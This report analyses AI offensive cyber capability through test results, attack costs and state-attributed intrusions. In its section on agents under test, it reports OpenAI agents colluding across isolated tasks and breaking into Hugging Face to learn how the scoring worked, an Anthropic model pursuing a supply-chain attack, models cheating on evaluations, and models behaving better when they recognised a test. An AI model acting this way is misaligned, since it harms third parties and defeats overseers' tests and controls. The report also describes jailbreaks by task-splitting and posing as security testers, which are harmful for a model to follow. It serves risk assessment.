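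Quick installation would still help against attackers who break into one office after another, since in the bottom row only 2,700 offices would remain exposed four weeks later. It would do little against a worm that spread on the first day. Lohn and Jackson found that faster installation greatly shortens exposure even when exploits are instantaneous, but their finding is more reassuring about ordinary intrusions than about the rare attacks that hit everyone at once.

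Halstead and Righetti expect a similar pattern. Unless policymakers act to speed up the installation of updates, they think releasing a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws would raise the risk of worms in the short term (two weeks to three months). Defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as versions that software makers have checked with AI replace older ones. They base this on how often large companies update their software. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, while Microsoft releases a major update every year and a new system about every three years.

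They are less sure about the longer term, which depends on how much software people produce, how many flaws its makers can remove before release, and how many AI keeps finding afterward. Their timetable also describes the effect of a single advance in AI. If a much better model appeared every few months, the next period of higher risk could begin before defenders had benefited from the previous one.

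### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that AI may favour attackers even if both sides adopt it at the same pace. A defender has to protect every system all the time, but an attacker needs only one way in, so a tool that makes finding one easier helps the attacker more.

Lohn gives an example in which the defender has a much better AI than the attacker. The defender's AI identifies a million flaws and methods of attack and blocks them all, while the attacker's AI finds only a thousand. If any one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker has a way in. If the defender has a 99.9% chance of covering each of the attacker's thousand, independently of the others, there is still a 63% chance that it missed at least one.

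That result depends on the two sides making their discoveries independently. Lohn also considers the case in which the better AI finds everything the weaker one does and more. In that case, the defender's million discoveries would include all of the attacker's thousand, leaving the attacker with nothing to use.

The truth probably lies between these cases, but no one has good data on where. Halstead and Righetti cite Garfinkel and Dafoe for the idea that automation could make the two sides' discoveries more alike. This is plausible because two people who run the same model on the same code may well get similar results. But attackers and defenders can also use different models, instruct them differently and connect them to different tools. How much their discoveries overlap matters a great deal, because a defender who searches first gains little if an attacker finds different flaws.

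Finding one flaw is also often not enough, because the attack can still fail at a later stage. Lohn points out that attackers inside a network must limit their use of computing power and data to avoid notice, while the defender can run the most capable model it can afford. The Heartbleed flaw was one exception, because it let attackers read other users' private data directly from websites, with few other defences in the way. An elite exploit faces nearly as few defences on each machine it reaches, although Halstead and Righetti note that modern security software may detect when one machine starts contacting many others.

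In Lohn and Jackson's model of deceptive emails, a large improvement in detection can cancel the attacker's gain from AI. They assume that 3% of recipients fall for each message written by a human, and that staff or software might report any message. The attacker's best plan is then to send 26 messages, which gives a 28% chance of getting in undetected. If AI writes messages that fool 30% of recipients, the chance rises to 84% with only nine messages. It falls back to 28% if software catches 25% of the messages instead of 1%, an improvement that Lohn and Jackson call optimistic.

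Software makers can search a program for flaws before anyone else has it, an advantage attackers cannot copy. If they use AI to find and remove flaws before release, attackers with similar tools will find far fewer afterward. Lohn adds that makers can prove mathematically that some software is secure, so that even a far more capable AI could not break it directly, though the AI could still attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the reliability of the hardware.

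This advantage applies to new software and does little for the old programs that people keep running. AI will also help programmers write more software. Lohn expects some of it to include AI components, which attackers can often deceive or manipulate. The total number of flaws could rise even with every release checked, if the amount of code grows faster than the checking improves.

### Early access for defenders

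An AI developer can try to give defenders a lead by letting them use a new model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and released through Project Glasswing only to selected partners, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Aldasoro and colleagues want banks, central banks and security agencies to work together so that defenders get access to frontier models before attackers do.

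One developer cannot decide how long defenders keep such a lead. Only weeks after Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well on the British government's hacking tests. A lead also has to be long enough for users to install the resulting patches. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about a policy that would give vetted defenders a model four months before its general release. If it takes three months for 90% of users to install a patch, defenders would have one month to find the flaws and write the patches. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

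Early access most directly helps those who receive it, but much important code comes from people who are unlikely to get it. Large products often contain open-source code from small contributors who cannot pay for security staff. Lohn is fairly optimistic about this code, because checking it is mostly long, monotonous work that AI could take over with even modest advances. However, someone still has to run the model on the code and act on the results.

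There is some evidence that defenders are already using the new models. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Each fix removes a flaw that an attacker might have found. But the count includes flaws of every severity, however they were found, so it doesn't show how many AI found or how many an attacker could have used. Firefox is also a favourable case because it normally updates itself, which avoids much of the delay in installing fixes.

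Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the number of fixes will stay high or fall as the flaws run out. The answer would help settle the question that Lohn and Jackson's formula raises. If the number fell steadily while equally capable models kept searching, that would suggest that AI can exhaust most of the flaws it is able to find and that defenders can get ahead. If the number stayed high for years, AI would seem less likely to exhaust the flaws, which human hunters have never managed to do.

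Meanwhile, users have a growing number of urgent patches to install. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number of critical flaws (those scoring at least 9 out of 10 for severity) recorded in the US government's public database rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They caution that such counts also reflect growth in the software industry and in the number of people looking for flaws. Whatever the cause, organisations that test each update before installing it now have more to test, so defenders' success at finding flaws may further delay installation, which was already the slowest step.

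## Controlled tests, and tests that reached real systems

Researchers use controlled tests to measure how well AI finds flaws, writes exploits and moves through a network. They give a model a target, a goal and a budget, and count how often it succeeds. They usually set the budget in *tokens*, the small units of text and code that a model reads and writes.

AI developers run these tests on their own models and decide which results to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, designs its own tests and often gets access to models before release. Some private companies also test models in cooperation with the developer, so they are less independent than AISI.

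### Short tasks with a planted flaw

AISI's basic test is a set of 95 short *capture the flag* exercises. In each one, the testers plant a vulnerability in a system and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. The model has to exploit the vulnerability to retrieve the flag. The exercises have four levels of difficulty. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the apprentice level corresponds to one to three years of experience in cybersecurity and the expert level to ten or more.

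Models improved very quickly on these tasks. In the two years to late 2025, their success rate at the apprentice level rose from under 10% to about 50%, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison, which Aldasoro and colleagues reproduce, Mythos scored 68.6% on the expert tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a gap too small to rank the two models.

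AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the trend by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a 5.9-fold increase per year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

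The general direction is clearer than the exact rate. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI derives a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software tasks set by METR, a research non-profit. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six on every attempt, so the suite can't measure how much further the model's ability extends. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. The results therefore understate what the new models can do with more tokens.

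High scores on short tasks don't necessarily mean that a model can carry out a real attack. Each task tests one skill and always contains a flaw to find, whereas a real intruder may spend weeks on a system with no usable flaw. Models can also raise their scores by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached the answer as well as whether it did.

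### Attacks on a simulated network

To test whether a model can link many steps together, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the model can attack without harming anyone. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues describe the first ones in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026). The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, including stealing saved passwords and gaining higher privileges, to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

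In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. GPT-5.5 also finished in three of ten attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished in six of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better on this range. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the two versions' 20 attempts, the newer one would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts. This is a stronger sign of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

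Success also depends on how many tokens the attacker pays for. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos was still making progress when it reached that limit. An attacker who paid for more could probably get further.

These ranges were easy targets in important ways. Their builders had planted vulnerabilities that formed a path through the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

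### A hardened network

AISI responded by building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. Building the range took five months, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The goal was administrative control of the research network, and nobody deliberately built in a route to it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would reach that goal.

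AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the services they faced, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

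Twelve successes in 12 attempts are good evidence that the model is reliable, at least on this one network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times.

However, a setup mistake made the starting position easier than AISI intended by giving the models access to internal systems from the beginning, though not login details. The result therefore mostly concerns what a model can do once it has that access. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had switched off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

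AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, because bigger budgets, better tools or human guidance could all improve it. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He was concerned because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

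### Exploits for real software

Developers have published more about writing exploits, the step that Halstead and Righetti consider the bottleneck for destructive worms. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas its successor, Mythos, did so 181 times. These figures are counts of successful attempts, not of different flaws exploited.

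OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models later in the year. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

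OpenAI based the rating partly on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs web-page code in several browsers. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In work led by human experts, it also broke out of the protected part of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

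OpenAI rated its own model, and outsiders can't check most of this work. But the rating meant the company had to delay parts of the release and add safeguards, so it had a reason not to exaggerate the model's hacking ability.

The security company Irregular provides a partial check, although it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 tasks on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

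| Difficulty as Irregular predicted it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI. The overall improvement is still large, and Astra found zero-days that its predecessor had missed in widely used products.

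Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating, which depends on success against hardened systems. The two companies may define "hardened" differently. A browser with strong protections may count as hardened for OpenAI but fall short of Irregular's top level.

The risk of very large losses depends more on whether any of these exploits could power a worm. None of those described clearly meets GovAI's definition of an elite exploit, which is unrelated to Irregular's level of the same name. OpenAI's browser attack works only when the browser opens a particular file. Another exploit raises the privileges of a user who is already on the machine. The closest is Irregular's exploit for a widely used database program, because it could be used over the network. But it gives an attacker only the database program's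 privileges, and Irregular doesn't say how many exposed servers run the program.

### What one attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated from token prices that a full AI-run attack would cost $50 to $10,000. They assume that an attack uses about 100 million tokens, the same number AISI allows for an attempt on The Last Ones. At cloud prices, that many tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos, depending on how many are output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. They would cost about a fifth as much on models such as GPT-5.5, and $50 to $100 on the cheapest models, such as DeepSeek.

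These prices are per attempt, so if Mythos succeeds in three attempts out of ten, each success costs about $17,000 to $33,000. A human expert charging a hypothetical $100 an hour would do the same 20 hours of work for $2,000, so on these figures AI still cost more than an expert in April 2026. AI's advantages were speed and the ability to run many attacks at once without finding more experts.

The low end of the range is more misleading, because cheap models often don't finish. AISI tested two *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to about step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack that costs $50 but never gets beyond the early steps is useful only to someone who needs just those steps.

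But AISI's own costs are much lower than the estimate. It puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. This is probably because an agent sends the same material to the model repeatedly, and providers charge much less for input they have recently processed. If so, Aldasoro and colleagues' figure for Mythos may also be several times too high.

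The question mattered less by December, when GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a success on Zero Energy, a much harder target, was $168. Its fastest run cost about $50, and GPT-6 Astra's median was $429. If a successful attack brings in $50,000, as in the earlier example, an attacker who pays $168 per attempt breaks even with one success in about 300 attempts.

Besides paying for tokens, an attacker has to get access to the model, choose victims, avoid the police and turn the break-in into money. Access may become easier as open-weight models get closer to the frontier. AISI found that the best of them trailed it by four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Users of open models can remove the safeguards, and no company can monitor those users or cut them off.

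### From a test score to a disaster

None of AISI's published ranges has had human defenders. A median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, long enough that a watchful security team might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. On Irregular's separate set of tasks on evading detection, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws. If stealth improves more slowly than the other skills, organisations that monitor their networks closely will keep more of their protection than those that rely on keeping intruders out.

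Real networks also differ from simulated ones in ways that can help either the attacker or the defender. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use and which might confuse a model that had succeeded elsewhere. It also had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines. Even weak attackers can exploit such weaknesses, so their absence may have made the test harder than attacking a real network.

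The tests are weaker evidence about what unskilled attackers could do. AISI's specialists set up the models and then left them to work alone, and AISI did not measure how much Astra would help a human attacker. Someone with little skill should in principle be able to use a model that needs only a goal. But AISI switched off the safeguards for its tests, and someone using the public version would have to get around them.

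OpenAI reports that when it tried to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. But real attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI monitors users and can block them. One success would also not guarantee help through a whole attack. Resistance to these tricks can decline in newer models. According to thezvi's quotations from the system card, OpenAI found that it had worsened in the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted them before release.

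The largest gap is between controlling one network and causing losses above $1 billion. The Last Ones ends when the model has taken over about 20 machines, and Zero Energy when it has administrative control of one company's research systems. Neither includes a payload, a worm that spreads to other companies, or the victims' efforts to restore their systems. In the formula for the yearly rate of disasters, these results are evidence of how many actors are capable and how often they succeed, but they provide little evidence of the share of successes that become disasters. Exploits for widely used software are more direct evidence of that share. Risk models that start from benchmark scores have to rely on expert judgement for the rest of the gap.

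### When agents under test attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked.

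OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that the agents compromised a third party's systems, but gives no figure for the loss. Astra was not involved in the incident. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

AISI reported that, during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed cases in 2026 in which agents under test got into real organisations' systems.

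Unlike simulations, these cases provide evidence about real targets. Hugging Face was a working technology company, and no tester had weakened it to make an exercise possible. But incidents are a poor basis for estimating a success rate, because they come to light when an attack at least partly succeeded, and nobody knows how many other real systems agents probed without getting in. One break-in by hundreds of agents is also weak evidence of what a single agent could do for a criminal with a small budget.

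The cases also show that attacks can come from AI agents, which a count of able and willing actors leaves out. Fear of arrest or retaliation restrains criminals and states, but not an agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score. Such an agent also isn't trying to cause as much damage as possible, so any harm would be a by-product. Much of the damage from NotPetya, which also began with a supply-chain attack, may have been a by-product too.

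Whether newer models are less likely to do this depends on the test. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But AISI found the opposite ranking when it simulated opportunities for supply-chain attacks. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

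One possible explanation is that OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack and trained Astra to avoid that kind of misbehaviour, but not every similar kind. Another is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring.

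Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use, but testers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, and then they depend on isolation. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection, and in October it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Only a limited number of organisations can now run the most capable models without safeguards. If open-weight models reach Astra's level in 2027, anyone with enough computing power will be able to do so, and many of them will take less care.

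## Intrusions attributed to states

Real intrusions provide evidence about targets that weren't built for a test, but they are harder to study than simulations. Companies that investigate an intrusion usually see only the part that passed through their own products, and the victims often stay anonymous. Attribution is also uncertain. Security companies call a group "China-nexus" or "China-linked" when its tools, targets and habits point to China, but this evidence doesn't prove that the Chinese government ordered the intrusion.

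### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

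The operators built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be security staff testing defences. Claude studied the targets' networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the network, and which data to take.

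Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests but doesn't explain how it divided up the work. In one of its two examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator contributed about 4% of the working time in the first example and 5% in the second. Neither these figures nor Anthropic's estimate measures how much the human decisions mattered, since a few minutes spent choosing the right target could matter more than hours of scanning.

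An operator who spends six minutes on every two and a half hours of Claude's work could in principle supervise 25 such jobs at once. The real number was probably lower, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

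Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account. The company names no victims and publishes no logs or technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own data. They have to take its word for the number of breaches, the AI's share of the work and the attribution to China. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. It recommends using AI, which it sells, for cyber defence, but it had to admit that attackers had got past its safeguards. Its description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention" is hard to reconcile with people's approvals at every important stage.

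Anthropic gives no figure for the damage. The intruders took passwords, system configurations and sensitive operational data, and they seem to have handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. They relied mostly on ordinary penetration-testing tools and focused their own programming on connecting these tools to Claude. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that AI lets a well-resourced group attack more targets at once. Anthropic says less experienced groups may now be able to do the same, but this case doesn't show whether they can.

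### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a China-linked spying group that it has followed since 2021. On 17 October 2026 the group began using ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework that connects a language model to hacking tools. Over the next 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

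CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the operation, which are more direct evidence of who did what than the speed of the requests. A main agent assigned work to other agents, which planned and carried out each intrusion and kept a shared record of their findings. If one approach failed, they tried another. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

The operator sometimes supplied what the agents needed most. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 copy of its mail directory. The copy contained security keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the agents used them to read people's mail. The four-year-old leak contributed at least as much to that success as the model's hacking ability.

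The number of victims is very uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a *backdoor*, a hidden means of getting back in. But according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, including some where it has only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 70%, a range too wide to be much use in a risk model.

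The increase in speed is clearer. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have been useless, so the agents didn't necessarily get 38 times as much done.

In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times what AISI allowed for an attempt on its simulated company network. ARTEX ran mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reading 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 at AISI's rate for DeepSeek V4-Pro, or $700 to $1,400 at the list prices that Aldasoro and colleagues used for the cheapest models. These amounts are trivial for a state. Vapor Panda may have paid even less by running models on its own machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations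 using AI tools*.

DeepSeek V4-Pro performed poorly on AISI's network, where it worked without human help. Vapor Panda still broke into real organisations with DeepSeek models, presumably because human guidance, old stolen data and a wide choice of targets made up for the models' limits. An attacker with 200 targets can succeed by finding the weakest few. Tests of whether a model can defeat one particular network may therefore underestimate its usefulness to a spy who only needs access to any one of several ministries.

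Two experts disagreed about the attackers' skill, though neither claimed that the AI ran the campaign by itself. Meyers considered Vapor Panda a sophisticated group that AI had enabled to pursue hundreds of targets at once. He thought the main danger was the speed and scale of familiar methods, and that organisations with good monitoring, which CrowdStrike sells, could still detect them. Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* also reports his view that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking.

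### A supplier and several US agencies

Microsoft attributed a separate set of ARTEX attacks to Storm-0940, another China-aligned group. In several cases, the group gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. Its victims included users of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which stores copies of organisations' data. According to an FBI alert cited in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), this compromise exposed more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts.

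This case comes closer than Vapor Panda's to the conditions for a correlated loss, because a single supplier connected the victims. An intruder who wanted to cause lasting damage would also value access to backups, because organisations need them to recover from a destructive attack. But the FBI describes the result only as access, and the number of accounts within reach does not show how many the group entered or harmed.

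In December 2026 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that China-linked hackers were probably behind breaches of several US agencies. The officials were quite confident that such hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The Times linked the AI tool ARTEX to intrusions into the FBI's national crime database and Department of Agriculture systems.

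Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained particularly sensitive information in these breaches. A US official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information. The FBI's alert about ARTEX doesn't mention the breaches or attribute them to China, and the Chinese embassy denied the accusation, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

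If the officials are right, the attackers' methods were fairly ordinary. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* explains that tools like ARTEX flood targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities. Slow patching becomes riskier when an agent can try every known flaw against hundreds of organisations.

### A framework built for spying

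One drawback of ARTEX for spies is that defenders can learn to recognise it. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reproduces CrowdStrike's advice to search for specific traces that the tool leaves. A group that wrote its own framework could avoid those traces.

In November 2026 Google reported evidence that a China-linked group was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Google had previously seen a Chinese group, possibly the same one, experiment with AI tools to automate both exploitation and the work that follows it.

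Google's finding is evidence only of investment, because Google did not report how many victims there were or how well the framework works. GTG-1002 had already built its own framework around Claude a year earlier. It matters more whether such frameworks will become harder to detect. Google says that current ones "trade stealth for velocity" but expects their stealth to improve. Until then, the most careful spies have a reason not to use AI agents against their most valuable targets, and investigators may be seeing a disproportionate share of careless operations.

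### The Binance theft

In an intrusion attributed to a state, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises the initial account that Binance published on 3 November.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that develops the wallets storing Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the hackers had already learned about his role and his colleagues. In September they gave a second engineer a fake job interview and persuaded him to download malicious code as an assignment. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two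 wallet engineers' computers. Nine days later, they used this access to transfer money for nearly four hours.

The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea on 31 October, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Two companies that trace cryptocurrency had blamed the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, within a day of the attack. North Korea rejected the claim, and Kim Jong-un's sister called it a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). President Trump said, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). The attribution is fairly strong because three investigators agree, but they may have relied on much of the same evidence.

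Binance says the attackers used the company's own AI. Its statement, quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among their techniques. Binance has not explained publicly what the tool could do or how the hackers turned it against the engineers. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out that the other steps didn't require a language model. His list includes the fake recruiter, the malicious file, reused passwords and overly broad permissions.

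AI also served as bait, since the engineer who downloaded the tampered software in June was trying to install an AI coding tool. The hackers may have used AI themselves, for instance to write messages or code, but Binance's account contains no evidence of this. Candid.Technology's *FBI blames North Korea for $308 million crypto hack* describes how North Korean hackers had already used similar methods in 2024, when they posed as a recruiter and stole $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM. It would therefore be wrong to count the Binance theft as a $6.3 billion loss caused by AI hacking ability. It is also unclear whether the hackers needed the internal tool, because they already controlled one engineer's computer and might have found another way to reach his colleagues.

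The theft does point to another way AI could increase losses. An internal AI tool is useful because it can reach many systems and act on an employee's behalf, and an intruder who takes it over gains the same reach. Google has seen a suspected North Korean group exploit AI tools in a similar way at other cryptocurrency companies. After breaking in, the hackers changed the settings of an AI coding assistant so that opening it would download a backdoor. This risk grows as companies adopt AI, even if attackers' own models don't improve. If many companies relied on the same vulnerable assistant, their losses could also become correlated.

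The amount stolen was about 20 times the DMM theft and four times the previous record, the $1.5 billion that the FBI (2025) says North Korea took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion, more than twice the Bybit total. Binance used its own money to replace 98% of the stolen assets, which protected its customers but shifted the loss to the company rather than reducing it.

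The loss passes the $1 billion threshold for a single victim, but like the Bybit theft, it was a transfer. The wider effects included a fall of nearly 5% in the price of Bitcoin and a suspension of withdrawals, but no other company's systems stopped working.

The theft illustrates why attackers persist despite low success rates. Binance said it had blocked 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If one attempt in 58 succeeded and brought in $3.5 billion after the freezes, the average return was about $60 million per attempt. This figure is rough because Binance may not have counted every attempt, and some were surely much less serious than others. But at roughly this rate of return, North Korea could already afford large teams of human hackers. Cheaper AI agents would therefore matter mainly if they let it run more such campaigns at once or made them more likely to succeed.

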